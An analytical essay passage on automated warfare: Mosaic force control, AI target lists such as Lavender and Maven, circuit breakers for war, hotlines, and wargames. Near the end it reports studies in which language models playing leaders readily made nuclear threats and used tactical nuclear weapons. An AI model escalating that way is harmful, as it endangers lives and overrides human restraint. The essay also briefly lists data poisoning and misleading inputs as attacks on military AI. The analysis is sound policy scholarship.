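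Clark and colleagues start from what they see as a weakness of US forces. The most effective formations, such as carrier strike groups, are large, expensive and few, so they are easy to find and commanders are reluctant to risk them. Commanders direct them from theatre-wide headquarters over links that an enemy will try to jam, and can act only as fast as their staffs can plan. Clark and colleagues would rely instead on many smaller units that commanders can combine differently for each task. One might carry a sensor, another a jammer and a third missiles. The aim is to make faster and better decisions than the enemy and confront it with several problems at once, instead of wearing down its forces.

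The work would go roughly like this:

1. A commander decides on an approach and enters tasks into a computer, along with an estimate of the enemy's strength.
2. The control system finds which units are within communication and able to help.
3. It combines them into packages and proposes courses of action.
4. The commander chooses one, and the system passes orders to the units.

Commanders would control whichever units they could reach, instead of trying to keep every link in a fixed hierarchy working under attack. An officer cut off from headquarters could carry on with nearby units, using software in place of a large planning staff.

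The plan needs a machine because even a small force can be combined in thousands of ways. Four sensor drones, three jammers and five missile launchers can form 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 different packages of one each. For three different tasks at the same time, with no unit used twice, there are 24 ways to assign the drones, 6 ways to assign the jammers and 60 ways to assign the launchers, or 8,640 possible plans in total. A computer can score them all in less than a second, while a staff would compare only a handful.

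Clark and colleagues ran three wargames in which some teams commanded a Mosaic force and others a traditional one. They compared the teams on the complexity of their operations, the number of independent actions they took, planning time and losses. They judged that the Mosaic approach did better on complexity and speed.

This is modest support for the idea. The people testing the concept were also its advocates. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the study, and Patt had been a deputy office director there and ran a robotics and AI company. The organisers of a wargame also decide how well the software and radio links work, so the games can suggest what commanders would do with a reliable control system but not whether engineers can build one.

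The design also probably would not leave operational command with people, since the control system would do much of the work of arranging forces. The commander would name the tasks but choose only from a list that the software generated.

Suppose the control system finds one plan that takes two hours and would probably lose a ship, and another that takes six hours and would probably involve no losses. How it ranks them depends on how it weighs time against lives. In the Almgren–Chriss model, the trader sets that kind of weight explicitly, as λ. If engineers set it inside a control system, they have made a commander's decision before the operation begins. A Mosaic commander would need to see the weight and be able to change it.

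The weight is also harder to set than λ. The fund knows how many shares it must sell and by when. A campaign has no such fixed total, so the software may commit the only nearby jammer to today's task when the commander will need it more tomorrow. Assignments that look sensible individually can together use up the forces the next phase needs.

### When software chooses the targets

Armed forces also use the opposite arrangement, in which software proposes targets in bulk and people approve or carry out each strike. Automation then operates above the level of the engagement, and people are the slowest part of the process. Some trading firms also have a model choose what to buy and a person place the order, but they rarely do this thousands of times a day.

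The best-known account comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the war in Gaza for +972 Magazine in 2024. They said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, officers knew it was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, yet some spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

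If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Spending an hour on each name would have taken one officer 37,000 hours, or about 18 years. An error rate of 10 percent would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list, and checking the target's sex would have removed very few of them.

The American figures come from a less contested setting. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses Maven, a system that combines data from many sensors and helps staff find targets. Probasco reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

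More proposals harm the check in two ways, as a simple formula shows:

mistaken strikes = proposals × share that are wrong × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose a staff reviews 100 proposed strikes a day, of which 10 percent are mistaken, and misses a fifth of the errors. It approves two mistaken strikes a day. If software raises the number of proposals to 1,000 with the same error rate, and the hurried staff now misses four-fifths of the errors, it approves 80 mistaken strikes a day, even though a person still approves every strike.

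The main decision in this arrangement is how certain the software must be before it adds a name to the list. Lowering that threshold makes the list longer and less accurate. An officer who approves individual names may never learn what the threshold is. Because it can determine how many people an army tries to kill and how many of them are the wrong people, the decision belongs to operational command, or even to government.

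Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that only produces a list may well fall outside it. The European trading rules similarly exempt algorithms that choose investments but leave a person to place the orders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing the gap by treating the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right. Official doctrine also hasn't yet supplied procedures for the people who use such software, so an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, offers units five draft procedures for AI targeting.

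Commanders could at least test whether officers' approval catches the software's mistakes. Airport security agencies insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could do the same in exercises by adding known civilians to the software's target list and counting how many the officers reject when they have 20 seconds, 72 seconds or an hour per name.

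## Which protections that markets have are missing in war?

Armed forces that copy trading firms' limits and kill switches do not get the other protections those firms rely on. An exchange can cancel some mistaken trades and halt trading for every firm at once. Trading losses are financial, a firm that stops trading can usually wait safely, and every trading day produces new data.

### Mistakes that nobody can cancel

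After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, so people who had sold shares for a cent got them back. No authority could reverse the deaths of the 290 people aboard the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down.

Trading errors can also all be measured in money. Knight lost nearly ten times as much as Citigroup, and both could set their risk limits in dollars. A commander can count casualties, lost aircraft or captured ground, but none of these counts measures how close a war is to spreading. The death of one head of state may do more to bring in another country than thousands of deaths on a static front.

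However, governments often respond to military accidents without escalating. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew. In 2023, Russian pilots forced a US MQ-9 drone to crash into the Black Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* cites both incidents, neither of which led to fighting. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* likewise says that accidents have raised tensions many times without leading to escalation. But people had days to decide how to respond to these two incidents, and an automatic reply to a first shot would take that time away.

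Losing a drone is closer to a financial loss, because nobody dies. Armed forces could therefore restrict automatic fire to missiles and drones. This would make most errors less harmful, but only if the machine can tell missiles and drones from crewed aircraft. The Patriot that killed the Tornado's crew had classified their aircraft as a missile.

### One engagement can change a war

Selling the fund's million shares takes about 5,000 sales of around $10,000 each, so one bad sale hardly affects the result. In war, a single strike can draw in a country that is not fighting. The accidental US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 set off a diplomatic crisis (Keating, 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*).

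Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation researcher whom Keating interviewed, gives a less obvious example. In his scenario, the United States tries to launch a conventionally armed intercontinental missile at a Chinese target, but the launch fails. Battle-management software then assigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The assignment is efficient, but China's leaders would have seconds instead of minutes to decide whether they were under nuclear attack. A program that ranks plans by speed and expected losses would not take that danger into account.

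In a commentary for the think tank CSIS, James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen argues more generally that tactical decisions always have strategic effects, so nobody can separate out the decisions that are safe to automate. His claim is too strong for a gun shooting at a missile in mid-ocean, but it fits Herzog's submarine.

A single order can be dangerously large in markets too, as the $4.1 billion sale in 2010 was. Firms cap order size, and commanders can similarly reserve some engagements for people, such as any launch from a submarine or any shot near a neutral ship. This is easier for firms because they can calculate an order's size before sending it. The political weight of a strike depends on how foreign leaders interpret it, which a commander has to guess when writing the rule.

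### An enemy can attack during the pause

A market maker can stop trading and keep what it holds, though it may lose money if prices fall. Stopping is more dangerous for an air defence battery, because it may lose its crew and the enemy can choose when to attack.

Suppose a ship's crew suspects a fault in its automatic defences and wants to switch them off for ten minutes. An enemy who notices the pause can attack during it, so the crew can't rely on the low odds of a random attack. Those odds would be about 1 in 1,440 if missile attacks came at random, once every ten days on average. Traders sometimes exploit a rival's absence, but market prices do not usually fall because one firm has stopped trading.

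A ship's crew that suspects a fault in its automatic weapons could keep them running but require a person to approve each shot, or ask another ship to provide cover while technicians look for the fault. The US Army kept its Patriots on standby in 2003 after the first mistaken shootdown. These options suit a force that has plenty of warning or a weak opponent. An approval step helps little when a crew first sees a missile 40 seconds before impact, so switching off automatic fire is hardest for the forces that need it most.

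### Few wars to learn from

A trading firm can learn a lot about a program's reliability in a morning. If the program makes an error with probability *p* each time, the chance that it completes *n* tries without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After 5,000 trades without an error, a firm can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,700. The Patriot made only 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if all 11 had been correct, the same calculation would have shown only that its error rate was probably below 24 percent.

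The calculation also holds only if later cases resemble earlier ones, and an enemy tries to make sure that they don't. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, lists ways to exploit an opponent's reliance on automation. An enemy can corrupt the data used to train a system, feed it misleading inputs, jam it, or take advantage of its predictable behavior. Sarao did something like the last of these in the futures market, but regulators could later prosecute him.

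Nuclear warning is the extreme case of scarce training data. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that engineers would have to train a launch-detection algorithm on simulated data because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks.

Horowitz also describes how trust in a technology tends to develop. Users at first trust it too much, then trust it too little after some accidents, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. Traders see results every day, which should help them reach that last stage sooner. An army may fight its first war with a system while its officers still trust it too much or too little.

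Markets also lack data on rare events. US exchanges have triggered their market-wide circuit breaker on only five days since 1988. Armed forces can test missile defences on ranges, and the war in Ukraine now supplies daily data on drone attacks, but neither shows how the automated forces of the United States and China would affect each other in a crisis.

Some of the new data is also hard to verify. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a reported test in Ukraine in which machines made the final decision to kill. It argues that governments may start adapting to fully autonomous weapons before anyone confirms the report. An army could therefore design its systems to counter capabilities that an opponent is only rumoured to have, while a trading firm can at least see its rivals' prices.

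### Nobody to call "time out"

According to Scharre, an important difference between markets and war is that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", so armed forces have to build their own fail-safes.

Outsiders sometimes stop wars. Allies put pressure on governments, and mediators arrange ceasefires, but this usually takes days or weeks and needs the consent of those fighting. This is no help in a minutes-long exchange between automated systems.

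A force's fail-safes also restrain only its own weapons. They can stop a faulty system before it empties its magazine, which would be a large gain, but they can't stop an enemy's system from responding to the first few shots.

### A circuit breaker for war

Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that war has no central authority. Their 2025 essay proposes to put the referee's job into the weapons' software instead, by treaty:

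1. Governments agree on an "escalation metric", which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of battlefronts and the variety of weapons in use.
2. The treaty requires every military AI system to contain a breaker that responds to the metric. This includes systems that only advise commanders.
3. If the conflict escalates too quickly, the breaker pauses or scales back offensive action by all these systems.
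4. Sensors and intelligence systems keep running, so commanders can see what is happening while they decide what to do.

The metric is the weakest part. A few invented events show why:

| Event | Combatants | Battlefronts | Kinds of weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker sinks an aircraft carrier with a type of missile it has already used | Down by up to 5,000 | No change | No change |
| The attacker lands 200 troops on an undefended island | Up by 200 | Up by one | No change |
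| The defender calls up 50,000 reservists | Up by 50,000 | No change | No change |

Sinking the carrier could be the most dangerous event in the war, but the metric would stay level or fall. The defender's call-up would probably change the metric most. Engineers could add deaths, lost ships or distance from a capital to the formula, but somebody would have to decide how many deaths should count as much as the loss of one carrier.

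An exchange also knows every price in its own market. Armies hide their numbers, so each side would have to estimate the metric that triggers its circuit breaker, and one side's breaker might trip without the other's. A side that saw the threshold approaching might also fire everything it could beforehand, as investors may sell before an expected trading halt.

The three cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent and call it highly successful. Its inspectors, however, can count shells and watch workers destroy them. Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is, and checking from outside whether its software will obey a pause would be at least as hard.

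### Would either side honour the pause?

During a trading halt, the exchange executes no trades, so no firm has to decide whether to comply. Under the treaty, each government could override its own breaker. The numbers below are invented and show how much each result is worth to side A and then to side B:

| | B pauses | B keeps attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A keeps attacking** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

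If B pauses, A gets 4 by attacking and 3 by pausing. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by attacking in either case, and so does B. Both attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton use the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why an AI system built to win might escalate. The same reasoning applies to the governments that are supposed to leave the circuit breaker on, and the essay doesn't explain what would stop them from overriding it.

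The essay would leave the sensors on so that commanders can follow events, but this might also expose cheating. Suppose the pause lasts an hour, the benefits in the table build up evenly over that hour, and a side that detects an attack starts fighting again at once. If A cheats and B notices after 15 minutes, A gets 4 for a quarter of the hour and 1 for the rest, an average of 1.75, compared with 3 for pausing. With these numbers, A gains from cheating only if B takes more than 40 minutes to notice.

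An attack may bring most of its benefit in the first few minutes, for instance by destroying the other side's air defences. If one government expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking, however good the sensors are. Fast detection therefore makes a pause workable only between governments that already expect each other to honour it.

Suppose the danger of nuclear war makes a fight that neither side pauses worth −10 to each instead of 1. If A is certain that B will keep attacking, A now prefers to pause, because pausing is worth 0. Each side then has a reason to convince the other that it can't stop attacking.

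Keating describes a thought experiment by Horowitz in which President Kennedy, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, programs American ships to fire automatically on any Soviet vessel that runs the blockade. The threat would have been more believable because Kennedy could not have backed down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. A circuit breaker required by treaty would weaken such threats, so a government that depended on them would have a reason not to sign.

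### Aggressors who stay below the trigger

Brown, Gould and Hamilton do give three answers to another objection, that an aggressor could achieve its aims without setting off the breaker.

The first is to design the metric to detect subtler aggression. A more sensitive metric would also pause fighting more often, which can reward whoever moved first. In the example above, the attacker lands on an undefended island, the defender calls up its reserves, and the call-up trips the breaker. The breaker then bars the defender's systems from attacking while the attacker holds the island.

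They also suggest letting defenders respond in proportion. That would solve the island problem if both sides agreed on who was defending. In the fictional war by Price and colleagues, each side believed it was acting in self-defence, and at the peace talks each claimed it had only reacted to the other. Software would have to determine within seconds which side was defending.

Their last answer is to accept that defenders might suffer short-term tactical defeats, in exchange for keeping a skirmish from growing into a wider war. This tradeoff may be good for two nuclear powers disputing an uninhabited reef. It is much worse for a country that loses a city and might have had little say in the treaty. Investors give up less in a trading halt, because they still own the same shares when it ends.

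The politics are also unfavourable. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites the 2025 US national security strategy, in which the US vows to dominate autonomous weapons. Sauer (2021), who supports regulation, finds in *Stepping back from the brink* that the weapons' military value makes them hard for states to give up, but he still thinks a binding duty to keep meaningful human control is feasible. Such a duty would be easier to agree on than a shared metric, but it would not stop both sides at once.

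### Limits that need no referee

Some safeguards are worth having even if the other side refuses them. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security, reached this conclusion after running a tabletop game with Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The game imagined a South China Sea crisis about six years ahead, with large fleets of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft on both sides. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players thought the US and its allies should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China rejected or broke them.

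Shugart argues that the US would give up little by adopting the rules, since it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. The rules would also remove one source of accidents. Suppose each side's vehicles have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious collision in a month, for a total of nearly 4 percent. If the rules halved the American share, the total would fall to about 3 percent, even without similar rules in China.

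This works for collision rules because a safer vehicle is not much weaker in a fight. The argument doesn't cover a promise to switch off automatic missile defences, which would leave a country more vulnerable if the other side attacked.

Governments can also talk to each other during a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but Scharre shows that it might have helped little in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

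The Soviets could have called the Pentagon, but they would have learned nothing from a denial, because the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, and such a call would not have changed those odds. A hotline is more useful when a government can back its words with something the other side can see, such as a ship turning round.

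The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union worked earlier in a crisis, by having navies share information and notify each other so that they didn't misread routine movements. Horowitz judges that it only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. It also doesn't fully cover uncrewed vehicles. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* describes a Russian fighter dumping fuel and flying in front of an American drone, which would have violated the agreement if the drone had been crewed. Other rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as posting a lookout.

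CNAS (2024) recommends amending existing US–China agreements, but acknowledges that successful measures of this kind have been rare. Horowitz proposes a new agreement in which countries would tell each other about the autonomous systems they deploy. A government whose drone had malfunctioned could then try to persuade its rival that the attack was an accident, which is especially hard to show when the fault is in software. Horowitz expects this to work best in peacetime.

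Countries can also agree in advance on decisions that no machine may make. In late 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that US law now calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. These rules do not need an escalation metric, but they leave a president free to act on a machine's bad advice.

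### What wargames can show

Researchers cannot observe a flash war, so they use wargames to simulate one. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, used a wargame in which players had AI and autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

The players also used different autonomy settings to show resolve, much as Kennedy might have done with automatic ships. A trading firm has no reason to advertise that it has disconnected its kill switch. In a military crisis, removing a safeguard can be a threat, so the people in charge may deliberately choose the more dangerous setting.

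RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends games with more scenarios. A single game can show that a path to escalation exists, but not how likely it is. The outcome also depends on how the designers expect machines to behave. The study's authors think machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

A Hoover Institution game that Keating played in autumn 2025 comes closer to automated engagement under human command. American congressional staff and China specialists took the roles of senior Chinese military leaders in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The players could let an AI system coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and fire at threats. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

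Keating's group switched the system on but required a person's order before it could fire. Every other group also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some people aboard. The US began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and China and the US came close to war.

The script called for the malfunction, so the game can't show how often such a system would fail or whether human approval would prevent a failure. It does show that officials in one setting preferred to keep control even after assurances that the system was reliable. But they were in a Washington conference room, where a slow decision put them in no danger of a missile strike.

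Researchers can learn more by repeating a scenario with many groups. The Hoover Institution (2023) had already written a very similar crisis scenario, with the same aircraft carrier. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) ran a US–China game with 107 national security experts and compared their choices with those of language models. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, based on another set of games, reports that human decisions remained central, but that once fighting had begun, players' ignorance of a rival's algorithms made escalation more likely. This finding supports Scharre's argument about secret algorithms.

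There is less evidence about cyberspace, where Scharre thinks a flash war is most plausible. In 2026, the US Army held a wargame on how much freedom to give AI agents that defend its networks. The aim was for agents to stop an intrusion themselves instead of only warning a person, but the exercise produced no definitive answers, according to Breaking Defense.

Games in which language models play the leaders matter for armies that ask such models for advice, but they provide little evidence about commanders who supervise automated weapons. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found marked differences between models in simulated nuclear crises. Keating reports that the models were very ready to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson expected the same in their own game, but their AI players at first avoided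 war.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton want the Pentagon to test battlefield circuit breakers in simulations. A game with human teams would test the payoff table better. Each team could have a secret override, and the organisers could count how many teams used it.

### When automation gives leaders more time

Horowitz argues that automation may sometimes lengthen the time for decisions, a possibility that *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also raised in 2019. If software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to consider whether the warning is real and how to respond. Most warnings about flash war assume that automation shortens this time.

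Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the launch, and an order takes 5 minutes to reach the forces. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide. If software cuts confirmation to 2 minutes, they have 23 minutes.

Automatic defence can have a similar effect at a lower level. A ship that can reliably shoot down incoming missiles doesn't have to destroy the launchers first, so its captain can wait for orders. Trading firms aim to divide work in a similar way.

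The extra time can disappear if the other side gets faster too. If its new missile arrives in 15 minutes, the leaders in the example have 8 minutes even with the faster software. Horowitz also warns that the growing speed of conventional war could make governments fear losing before they can decide anything. They might then prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or give local commanders authority to fire them.

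Horowitz expects countries that are confident of surviving a first strike to take fewer risks with automation. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to take them, because they have more reason to fear losing their weapons before they can use them. The leaders of such a country could use faster warning to check for a false alarm, as Petrov did, or to launch sooner.
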